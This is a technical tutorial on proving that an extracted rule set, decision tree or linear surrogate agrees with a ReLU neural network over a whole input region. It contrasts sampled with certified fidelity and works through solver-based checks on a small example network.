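# Proving that an extracted rule set, decision tree or linear model agrees with a neural network over a whole input region

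## What a surrogate is, and why agreement on samples is not agreement on a region

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. It may predict well without showing a reader why a particular input gets a particular output, because each output results from thousands or billions of multiplications. A common response is to build a *surrogate*, a much simpler model that imitates the network, and read that instead. A surrogate can be a short list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a linear formula. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count surrogates among the common forms of explanation for models too complex to read directly, and warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

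A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the network. This is usually called *fidelity*, and researchers usually measure it by running both models on a finite set of test inputs and counting the matches. That count, the *sampled fidelity*, doesn't cover inputs outside the set. *Certified fidelity* is a proved statement that the two models agree at every point of a stated region, or on a proved share of it. The difference matters most to someone who wants to use the surrogate in place of the network, for instance to argue that a loan model never rejects a certain kind of applicant. That claim is false if the network rejects even one such applicant whom the test set missed.

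### Networks, surrogates and regions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is built from units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant to get a number z, and output max(0, z). A unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. When the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input. The network as a whole therefore computes a function made of linear pieces that meet without jumps. A classifier turns the network's score or scores into a label.

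Common surrogates include rules, decision trees and linear models. A rule has the form "if feature 3 exceeds 2 and feature 7 is at most 0.5, answer A". A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives the answer at the leaf the input reaches. If every test compares a single feature with a threshold, the inputs that reach one leaf fill a box, called the *leaf box*. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. A user can treat the total as a prediction of the network's score or use only its sign as a label.

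The *region* R is the set of inputs over which someone claims agreement. R is usually a box, with one interval per feature, or a set bounded by linear inequalities. A *counterexample* is an input in R where the claimed agreement fails.

Many explanation tools already produce something close to such a claim. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a local explanation of a classifier at an input x as a region around x and a simple classifier meant to imitate the original inside it. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) fits this description well, because it returns a box around x and the constant answer "same label as x". LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, samples inputs close to x and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers there, according to the summary in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*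 (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018). SHAP, which scores features with Shapley values from game theory, does not fit, because it provides neither a region nor a simple classifier meant to imitate the original in one.

Explanations often leave out the region over which the surrogate is meant to agree with the network. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call rules, tree leaves and anchors "explicitly scoped" because anyone can check whether a given input falls under them. The scope of a local linear model is sometimes unspecified, which leaves no definite statement to prove or refute. The size of the region matters too. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that agreement is trivial and useless if the region contains only the input x, while a region that covers every input requires the simple model to replace the complex one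 altogether.

### How fidelity came to mean a percentage

Measuring fidelity on test points goes back at least to TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's outputs (Craven and Shavlik, 1995, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). An ordinary tree learner has less data for its lower splits because fewer training examples reach them. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating inputs. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root, and uses the network's output as the label. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split. To choose which node to expand next, it estimated the share of inputs that reach each node and the share of those on which the tree so far disagrees with the network, then picked the node with the largest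 product of the two.

TREPAN's splits could be more complicated than a threshold on one feature. An "m-of-n" split is satisfied when at least m of n listed conditions hold, so the region covered by a leaf is not always a box. A node became a leaf once the sampled inputs gave 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it shared one class. Even when the algorithm worked as intended, a leaf could therefore contain a minority of inputs that the network labels differently.

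Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test-set examples that the tree and the network classify the same way, as distinct from accuracy, the percentage that a model classifies correctly. On a heart-disease data set with 303 patients, the networks were 84.5% accurate, the extracted trees were 81.8% accurate, and fidelity was 94.1%, so tree and network disagreed on about 18 patients. Across the four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. These were good results for the purpose of getting a readable tree that beat trees learned directly from the data.

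The measure has hardly changed since. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) trained networks so that a small separate tree could imitate them in each of several regions fixed in advance, such as intensive-care patients at one level of severity. This is a step towards a claim with a definite scope, but the fidelity they report, between 0.876 and 0.910 on six data sets, is still the share of examples on which tree and network match. They consider a tree with about 89% fidelity trustworthy as an explanatory tool in most cases, but a clinician cannot tell whether a particular patient is one of those cases.

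### A network small enough to check by hand

Take inputs with two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that R is the unit square. Let the network have a single hidden unit:

N(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.5

The label is 1 when N(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. When x1 + x2 is at most 0.5, the unit is off and N(x) = −0.5. Elsewhere the unit is on and N(x) = x1 + x2 − 1. So the label is 1 exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and the boundary between the labels is the square's diagonal from top left to bottom right.

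The linear surrogate g(x) = x1 + x2 − 1 has the same sign as N everywhere on the square, so the two always agree on the label. Their outputs can still differ, as at the origin, where g gives −1 and N gives −0.5. Whether that difference counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted from the surrogate.

Matching the network with a tree is harder, because a tree can only split parallel to the axes. Consider a tree with four leaves that splits first at x1 = 0.5, then at x2 = 0.75 on the left side and x2 = 0.25 on the right. On each side, it outputs 0 below the second split and 1 above it.

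| Leaf box | Tree's label | Share of the leaf that disagrees | A counterexample | N at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.75 | 0 | 8.3% | (0.45, 0.70) | 0.15 |
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 > 0.75 | 1 | 25% | (0.10, 0.80) | −0.10 |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.25 | 0 | 25% | (0.95, 0.20) | 0.15 |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.25 | 1 | 8.3% | (0.55, 0.30) | −0.15 |

In each leaf, the diagonal cuts off a triangle with two sides of length 0.25 and an area of 1/32. The four triangles together make up 12.5% of the square, so the tree and network agree on the other 87.5%. This figure comes from geometry, not sampling. But every leaf contains some disagreement, so a certificate that has to cover whole leaves covers none of the square. For example, the rule "x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.25, therefore 1", read off one path of the tree, disagrees with the network on one in twelve of the inputs it covers.

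The same path works as an anchor for an input such as (0.9, 0.6). Anchors are usually judged by their *precision*, the probability that a random input from the box gets the same label as the input being explained. For uniformly distributed inputs, the precision here is 91.7%. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an anchor "perfect" only if its precision is 1. Raising the second threshold to 0.5 gives a perfect anchor in this example. Two numbers that both exceed 0.5 have a sum above 1, so every input in the smaller box gets label 1. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. The smaller box has an area of 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the leaf.

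### What samples can establish

The tree and N disagree on an eighth of the region, so ten uniform random inputs would all show agreement, giving a sampled fidelity of 100%, with probability 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. With a hundred inputs, that probability is negligible. Sampling is good at finding a disagreement this large, but it gets worse as the area of disagreement shrinks.

Suppose the two models disagree on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n for n above 30 or so. After a thousand draws without a disagreement, the tester can conclude at this confidence level that p is below about 0.3%, and after three thousand, that it is below 0.1%.

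Statisticians know this as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting zero events does not mean the treatment never causes the event. The bound 3/n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. It also assumes that the tester fixed the surrogate before drawing the test points, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a surrogate tuned until it passes them.

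The share p is also measured under the distribution that produced the draws, which may have little to do with the region. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the available data. The four-leaf tree then agrees with N on every data point, because along the line x1 = x2 both switch from 0 to 1 just after 0.5. A million test points would give a sampled fidelity of 100% and a 3/n bound of three in a million. Both figures would be correct for inputs on that line, yet the tree and N disagree on an eighth of the square. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly point out that the faithfulness of explanations in general depends on the data they are applied to, so it may need to be reassessed in each new setting.

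Disagreement on a small share of inputs can still be serious. For example, the rule list "if x1 + x2 > 1.99, answer 0; otherwise, if x1 + x2 > 1, answer 1; otherwise answer 0" matches N except in a triangle at the top right corner, with an area of 0.00005. A thousand uniform draws miss that triangle about 95% of the time. But N gives its highest scores on the square there, between 0.99 and 1, so the rule list is wrong where the network is furthest from changing its answer. The triangle's small size offers little protection if an adversary, or an optimiser searching for extreme inputs, picks the input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also proved that auditing local explanations from sampled outputs alone requires more data as the regions get smaller.

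### The 2019 check of Anchor and LIME

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) made the first systematic attempt to measure how often explanations from two popular methods, Anchor and LIME, fail somewhere in the input space. They tested boosted trees, which are ensembles of small decision trees whose scores add up, rather than neural networks. They trained the models with XGBoost on five public data sets, using 50 trees per class, each of depth 3.

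A model of this kind translates exactly into logic. Each path through each tree becomes a statement like "if these tests come out this way, this tree contributes this score", and the model predicts the class with the largest total score. To check an explanation, the researchers fixed the feature values it listed, left all other features free, and used the solver Z3 to search for an input that the model classifies differently. If Z3 proves that none exists, the explanation holds across the whole feature space. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample. On four of the five data sets, a check took less than 0.2 seconds on average.

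The researchers called an explanation *optimistic* if the listed values do not guarantee the prediction, *pessimistic* if they guarantee it but include an unnecessary feature, and *realistic* if they guarantee it with no unnecessary features. The table gives the shares of explanations that were optimistic and the average number of features in Anchor's explanations before and after the researchers corrected or trimmed them.

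| Data set | Inputs explained | Anchor optimistic | LIME optimistic | Features, Anchor | Features, valid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (credit risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

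The lengths partly explain the failures. On lending, one or two features usually settle the model's prediction, and Anchor's short rules are nearly always valid. On german, the corrected explanations average nine features and even the shortest valid ones average 6.3, while Anchor's rules have about two. Length does not explain LIME's failures. LIME requires a target length, and the researchers gave it the length of a valid explanation they had already computed for the same input, but it still mostly picked an insufficient set of features. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, later concluded that such feature sets can lead decision makers to overlook critical features.

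These percentages count explanations with at least one counterexample anywhere, so a rule that holds on 99.99% of the inputs it covers counts as optimistic, just like one that holds on half of them. Anchor's rules were only ever meant to hold with high probability. Shih, Choi and Darwiche describe an anchor as a set of feature values that is "highly likely" to keep its label when the rest vary. The study refutes the reading of an anchor as a sufficient condition, which is how people naturally read a rule of the form "if A and B, then reptile".

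The more serious objection is that the region the solver searched contains every combination of feature values, including ones that no real input has, such as a husband who has never married. Some counterexamples are surely of this sort, but not all. In a small demonstration with zoo animals, Anchor gave four conditions to explain why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad in the same data set meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

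Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much the implausible inputs matter. They mined each data set for rules without exceptions, such as "every husband is married", and restricted the solver to inputs that obey them. Their models included boosted trees and binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Averaged over their data sets, the share of Anchor's explanations that passed the check on the binarized networks rose from 6.6% to 70.1%, and LIME's from 8.2% to 47.9%. On boosted trees, Anchor's share rose from 13.9% to 73.0%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from implausible inputs, so any claim worth proving has to specify a plausible region. Roughly three in ten of Anchor's explanations still failed with those inputs excluded. The mined rules averaged about 99% accuracy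 on held-out data, so they occasionally exclude an input that could really occur.

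## Choosing the claim to prove

The four-leaf tree disagrees with N on an eighth of the square, yet some useful statements about the pair are true at every point. For example, N never scores above 0.25 in a leaf that the tree labels 0. Before running a solver, the user has to decide which statement they need and over which region. The solver will return a counterexample if the statement is too strong, but proving a statement that is too weak won't support the user's intended use of the surrogate.

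| Claim | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | for every x in R, g and N choose the same label | replacing the network's decisions with the surrogate's |
| ε-agreement | for every x in R, −ε ≤ g(x) − N(x) ≤ ε | predicting a quantity, or carrying a numerical bound over from g to N |
| Soundness of a rule | for every x in R, φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)) | relying on one rule without the rest of the surrogate |
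| Agreement where the network is confident | for every x in R with margin above η, g and N choose the same label | classification, when exact agreement fails near the boundary |
| Agreement on a share of R | P(g and N choose the same label) ≥ 1 − α, for x drawn from R | routine use, when rare disagreements are affordable |

The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. N outputs only one score, so its margin is that score's distance from zero, |N(x)|.

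Label agreement and ε-agreement do not imply each other. The surrogate x1 + x2 − 1 always has N's label, but its output differs from N's by 0.5 at the origin. The surrogate N(x) + 0.01 is always within 0.01 of N, but it gets the label wrong in a thin strip beside the diagonal. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) also found pairs of networks that satisfy one claim and not the other. However, if g is within ε of N and both take their label from the sign, their labels can differ only where |N(x)| is at most ε.

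### Rules and sets of rules

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) writes a rule for a network N as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the output. The rule holds if every input that satisfies φ gets an output that satisfies ψ. It doesn't restrict the output for other inputs, so a user can prove one path of a tree without proving the rest. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses a claim of this form for explanations that fix some features of an input. The claim is that the label stays the same whatever values the other features take.

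Wurm distinguishes several types of rule. All the examples below hold for N on the unit square.

| Type | What the condition may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | intervals on single features, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | if x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, then N(x) > 0 |
| Oblique | linear inequalities that mix features | if x1 + x2 > 1.5, then N(x) > 0.5 |
| M-of-N | a count of how many listed conditions hold | if at least two of x1 > 0.4, x2 > 0.7 and x1 + x2 > 1.2 hold, then N(x) > 0 |
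| Monotonicity | a comparison between two inputs, x and y | if x1 ≤ y1 and x2 ≤ y2, then N(x) ≤ N(y) |

Every propositional rule is also an oblique rule, and every oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with a single condition. A leaf box gives a propositional rule, while TREPAN's splits lead to M-of-N rules. Wurm interprets verbal rules such as "if x1 is big and x2 is small, the output is big" as monotonicity rules, which here means that raising x1 and lowering x2 never lowers the output. This can be proved without defining "big", but the verbal rule can't. A bank might want to prove, for example, that a higher income never reduces an applicant's score.

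Every rule in a set can be true of a network while the set leaves most of the network's behaviour undetermined. Wurm therefore defines two properties of whole sets. A set is *consistent* if at least one network satisfies all its rules, and *exhaustive* if the rules permit at most one output for each input. Take a network N with a single input x and the rules "if x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0" and "if x ≥ 0, then N(x) = 0". This set is consistent and exhaustive, because only the constant function 0 satisfies it. Without the second rule, the set is still consistent but no longer exhaustive, since ReLU(x) satisfies it too. If the second rule is instead "if x ≥ −1, then N(x) = 1", the set is exhaustive but inconsistent, because no output satisfies both rules for inputs from −1 to 0.

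Proving every rule for N also proves that the rules are consistent, because N obeys them all. A separate consistency check is useful before then, because a contradiction reveals a mistake in the extraction, and finding one doesn't require access to the network.

Exhaustiveness is too strong a requirement for rules about numerical outputs. Wurm proved that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive, the ReLU network N that obeys it computes a constant. These rules restrict the output at each input separately and never restrict its slope. If N is not constant, there is a small box in which its output varies and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. A second network can shift inputs slightly within that box before applying N. It computes a different function, but its outputs in the box are all values that N already takes there,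 so it also obeys every rule and the set is not exhaustive.

Comparing labels only requires the rules to give each input in R exactly one label. A tree always does this because each input reaches exactly one leaf. A loose collection of rules needs to be checked for inputs that no rule covers and inputs that get conflicting labels from different rules.

### Why trees rarely match a network's labels exactly

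N's label changes along the diagonal of the square. A tree with single-feature splits can change its label only along lines parallel to an axis, and the diagonal crosses each of those lines at one point. If the tree has finitely many leaves, all but finitely many points of the diagonal therefore lie inside leaf boxes. A small enough disc around any of these points fits inside one leaf. The tree gives the whole disc one label, while N labels half of it 1 and the other half 0, so the two disagree on a set of positive area.

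The same argument applies to any network whose decision boundary has a slanted piece. In a ReLU network, the boundary generally consists of flat pieces, and a piece is parallel to the axes only if the difference between the scores depends on a single feature there. Adding leaves to the tree reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. If a tree cuts the square into k equal vertical strips and splits each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, the tree and the network disagree on 1/(4k) of the square, which is 12.5% for two strips and 0.25% for a hundred.

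Exact agreement is a realistic goal when the original model is built from trees. According to Vidal and Ferry, the "born-again trees" algorithm, which Vidal and Schiffer introduced in 2020, turns any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that makes identical predictions everywhere. An exact match is possible because the ensemble's labels change only along axis-parallel boundaries.

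For regression, a tree with a constant in each leaf has a similar limit. If N's lowest value in a leaf is m and its highest is M, any constant is at least (M − m)/2 away from one of them, and the midpoint achieves this minimum error. In the leaf x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.25, N ranges from −0.25 to 1, so the best constant is 0.375, with a maximum error of 0.625. In each of the other three leaves, N's values span 0.75, so the best achievable maximum error is 0.375. With these four leaves, no choice of constants gives ε-agreement for ε below 0.625.

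### Agreement where the network is confident

The ranges of N in the leaves also prove that the tree and N agree wherever |N(x)| exceeds 0.25. N is at most 0.25 in both leaves labelled 0 and above −0.25 in both leaves labelled 1. Any x with N(x) > 0.25 must therefore be in a leaf labelled 1, and any x with N(x) < −0.25 must be in a leaf labelled 0. The threshold cannot be any lower, because N is exactly 0.25 at (0.5, 0.75), where the tree outputs 0.

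The claim excludes inputs with |N(x)| at most 0.25. This margin band makes up 43.75% of the square, although the tree disagrees with the network on only 12.5%. The claim covers the remaining 56.25%, whereas exact agreement over whole leaves covered none of the square.

Teuber and colleagues propose a version of this claim for two networks. They studied *pruned* networks, which are made by deleting parts of a larger network, and they argue that exact label agreement over a large region is typically impossible because pruning invariably changes behaviour. Earlier work had covered only small neighbourhoods of chosen data points. Their version, *δ-Top-1 equivalence*, requires the second network to choose the same class as the first wherever the first network's confidence is at least δ, where δ is at least one half.

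Confidence here comes from the softmax function, which turns scores z1, z2, … into positive numbers that add up to 1. Class i gets exp(zi) divided by the sum of all the exp(zj). If this is at least δ, then zi leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Dropping every term from the sum except those for i and one rival j can only raise the share of class i, so exp(zi)/(exp(zi) + exp(zj)) is also at least δ, and solving for zi − zj gives the bound. A confidence of 90% implies a lead of at least about 2.2, and 99% a lead of at least about 4.6. The condition on the lead is linear in the scores, so a solver can handle it much more easily than softmax.

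With more than two classes, the linear condition also admits some inputs with confidence below δ. For example, if there are ten classes and the winner leads each of the other nine by ln 9, the lead that corresponds to δ = 0.9, its confidence is only 50%. A proof that uses the linear condition still establishes the original claim, since it covers every input with confidence of at least 90%. However, an attempt at such a proof may fail because of an input that the original claim excludes.

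*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for replacing a large ensemble of trees with a smaller one, and gives a reason for leaving out the margin band even when exact agreement is possible. Models of similar accuracy often disagree on individual inputs, so a surrogate that copies the original's least confident decisions may only be preserving arbitrary choices. Copying these decisions can also require many more trees. Starting from 100 small trees trained on FICO credit data, the method needed 58 for exact agreement and 3 when it ignored inputs with a margin of at most 0.1.

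The argument is weaker when the surrogate is meant to explain decisions to the people affected. A loan applicant who just misses the cut-off is in the margin band, and may have the most reason to ask for an explanation. The claim also depends on the network's confidence, so if few inputs reach the threshold, the proof covers almost nothing. For three of the particle-physics networks they tested, Teuber and colleagues obtained a guarantee only at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷, and they call that guarantee extremely limited. A certificate like this should therefore come with the share of inputs outside the band.

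### Ties and near-ties

On the diagonal, N(x) is exactly 0, which counts as label 0. A surrogate that outputs 1 whenever x1 + x2 ≥ 1 disagrees with N only on that line. Uniform random testing would almost never find this difference, but a solver could return (0.5, 0.5) as a counterexample to exact agreement.

Researchers handle ties for the highest score differently. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026), which shrinks boosted tree ensembles, chooses the tied class with the lowest number. Wurm's classifying networks mark every tied class. Teuber and colleagues' formula for Top-1 equivalence requires any class with the highest score in the first network, even if tied, to have the highest score in the second, even if tied. Taken literally, this formula would hold for any second network that gives every class the same score, whatever the first network does.

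Many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in finite precision, so rounding errors can put an input close to a tie on the wrong side of the boundary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected an annual contest between verification tools. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it with an input outside the region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the network's outputs miss their constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

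A margin band wider than the rounding error avoids both problems because it removes ties and near-ties from the claim. Writing the claim in a language with a precise meaning also helps, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines one for questions about networks. Unlike version 1.0, it allows several networks in one question, which is necessary for comparing a network with a surrogate in network form.

### Choosing the region

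A box is the simplest region, and it matches the shape of a decision tree's leaves. But a box for ages 18 to 65 and 0 to 40 years of work experience includes a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. A *polytope*, a region bounded by linear inequalities, can exclude such cases with a constraint such as "experience is at most age minus 15".

If the network controls a machine, a natural region is the set of states that the machine can reach. An overestimate of this set is safe, because a proof over the larger set also covers the smaller one. However, the reachable states depend on which model is in control. If the surrogate always chooses the same action as the network, it visits the same states, given the same starting point and conditions. If its actions are only within ε of the network's, small differences can accumulate until the machine leaves the region computed for the network.

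For data about people or objects, the worst disagreement in a box may occur at an input that could never exist. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges this as a possible criticism of explanations that must hold across the whole feature space. Yajima and Matsui found a counterexample for the Adult income data that combined preschool education with 13.5 years of schooling, and never-married status with the role of wife. Another, for the COMPAS reoffending data, had both no prior offences and more than three.

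Requiring agreement on such inputs can make a surrogate larger for no practical benefit. In a two-feature illustration by Yajima and Matsui, a method that preserved every prediction reduced an ensemble from 30 trees to 11, while requiring agreement only on plausible inputs reduced it to 4. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) showed in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints between features, which lets in impossible inputs, may also greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

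We can leave implausible inputs out of the region only as far as we can write plausibility as constraints that the solver can use. The rules that Yu and colleagues mined, such as "every husband is married", translate directly into constraints. Yajima and Matsui wanted a more graded measure of plausibility, so they used a *Chow–Liu tree*, a probability model in which each feature depends directly on at most one other. They divide each continuous feature into a few intervals and score an input by the negative logarithm of its probability, so implausible inputs get high scores. The score is a sum of terms that each involve one or two features, and a solver can handle it with yes-or-no variables and linear inequalities. The region consists of all inputs whose score is at most a threshold τ.

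To set τ, they sort the scores of n further inputs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 inputs and α = 0.05, this is the 950th. A new input from the same source then falls in the region with probability at least 1 − α. If the solver proves that the original and smaller ensembles agree throughout the region, the two ensembles agree on a new input with at least that probability. This guarantee covers a share of the inputs, and it can fail if the inputs change over time. If the solver runs out of time without finding a counterexample, agreement on the region remains unproven.

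The guaranteed share of agreement can be much lower than the share observed in tests. At α = 0.8, the method removed 67.8% of the trees on average across 12 data sets, and the smaller ensembles matched the originals on 99.15% of test inputs. But the method guarantees only 20% agreement at that setting, and the 99.15% figure is sampled fidelity.

Plausibility is harder to specify for images, because no short list of constraints separates realistic pictures from noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes including in the claim a second network trained to generate realistic variations of the input. The guarantee is then only as good as that generator. Someone has to inspect each counterexample the solver finds to decide whether the classifier failed or the generator produced an unrealistic image.

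### What agreement does not establish

None of these claims implies that the network is right. If a surrogate agrees with a network on every label, it makes the same mistakes. A surrogate that agrees only approximately may also lose whatever made the network better than a simple model.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, showed this with medical insurance cost data. He measured fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. A linear surrogate trained to imitate a small network matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. In predicting the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. The ordinary regression was therefore a better choice than the surrogate for someone who wanted a readable model of insurance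 costs.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes. However, the surrogate predicted house values clearly worse than the network in the middle range and better than it at the top. Fidelity alone was therefore not enough to decide which model to trust.

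These are average fits on samples, whereas a certified ε would bound the difference between g and N on every input in R. The error of g on any such input would then differ from N's by at most ε. A surrogate with a small ε is therefore about as accurate as the network throughout the region, but the proof gives no reason to believe that the network's outputs are correct.

Agreement is also no evidence that the network works the way the surrogate does. On the unit square, the network ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1 gives the same labels as N, but its hidden unit is active throughout the interior, while N's is off wherever x1 + x2 < 0.5. The rule "answer 1 if x1 + x2 > 1" agrees with both networks on the whole square, so agreement with the rule cannot distinguish them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses solvers to check small programs meant to describe parts of a language model, makes the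 same distinction. Its proofs cover behaviour on a bounded set of inputs, and it explicitly does not claim that the original model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text, implements the program.

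## Checking agreement with a solver

To check whether g and N give the same label to every x in R, the user negates the claim and gives a solver the result, "for some x in R, the two labels differ", along with exact descriptions of R, N and g. The solver then searches the whole region for such an x. Any x it returns is a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exists, it has proved the original claim.

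*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure to compare pairs of networks with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver checks whether any values satisfy a formula built from arithmetic constraints with "and", "or" and "not", and gives an example if some do. The main alternative is a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities and can restrict some variables to whole numbers. A MILP solver can also measure the largest disagreement, which helps a user who is still deciding how strong a claim to make.

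### Encoding the network

Each unit's weighted sum is a linear equation, so it goes into either solver unchanged. Only the ReLU needs extra work. Write z for a unit's weighted sum and h for its output, max(0, z). In an SMT formula, each unit contributes two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The solver picks a case for each unit, checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution, and tries other combinations if they don't.

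A MILP has no "or". It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold throughout the region, and a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1. If l is negative and u is positive, four inequalities describe the unit:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. The second then allows only inputs with z ≤ 0, and the fourth holds automatically because z is at least l. With a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, the first allows only inputs with z ≥ 0, and the third holds because z is at most u. This two-case argument appears in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that, if every bound is valid on the region, the inequalities match the ReLU exactly and the match extends to a whole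 network. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit is always on or always off, so it needs no binary variable.

For N on the unit square, z = x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The last two inequalities become h ≤ 1.5a and h ≤ z + 0.5(1 − a), and the output is N(x) = h − 0.5.

MILP solvers mostly work by *branch and bound*. The solver first lets the variable a take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its maximum is at least as large as the true one. If the relaxed maximum doesn't settle the question, the solver splits the problem into a = 0 and a = 1 and repeats the step on each half.

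Tight bounds reduce the amount of splitting the solver has to do. If the user keeps the bounds for the whole square when checking the box where both inputs are at most 0.5, then setting a = 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) allows h = 0.75. The relaxed problem then gives a maximum of 0.25 for N, and the solver has to split to find the true maximum of 0. But z never exceeds 0.5 on this box, and setting u = 0.5 gives a relaxed maximum of 0 without any splitting.

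Even the best l and u usually leave some slack, because the inequalities use only the value of z and not the inputs that produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) demonstrates this with a unit that receives x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square. Similarly, N's hidden unit outputs 0.5 at (1, 0), but the relaxed constraints for the square allow anything up to 0.75. Tighter encodings add variables and constraints, so each step of the search takes longer.

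### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

A tree gives one answer throughout each leaf box, so the solver doesn't need an encoding of the tree at all. For a leaf with box B and label c, the user takes each rival class k in turn and solves

maximise N_k(x) − N_c(x) over all x in B,

where N_k is the network's score for class k. If the maximum is not positive for any rival, no class beats c anywhere in the box. The tree and network then agree on the whole leaf, as long as ties count in favour of c.

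A tree with 20 leaves and a network with 10 classes give 180 queries. Each query contains one copy of the network and one box, and the queries can run in parallel. Leaves that pass stay certified even if others fail. Each box is smaller than R, so recomputing l and u for it often fixes many units on or off.

N has only one score, so each leaf needs one query. In a leaf labelled 0, the solver maximises N, and the maximum must not be positive. In a leaf labelled 1, it minimises N, and the minimum must be positive, because N = 0 counts as label 0.

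The tree labels the leaf with x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.75 as 0. In this leaf, N is −0.5 when a = 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 when a = 1. The second expression is largest at the corner (0.5, 0.75), where it equals 0.25. The network labels this corner 1, so it is a counterexample. If the limit on x2 drops to 0.5, the maximum is exactly 0, at (0.5, 0.5), and the box passes the check.

| Box, including its edges | Tree's label | Optimum of N | Where | Is that point in the leaf? |
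|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.75 | 0 | maximum 0.25 | (0.5, 0.75) | yes |
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.75 | 1 | minimum −0.25 | (0, 0.75) | no |
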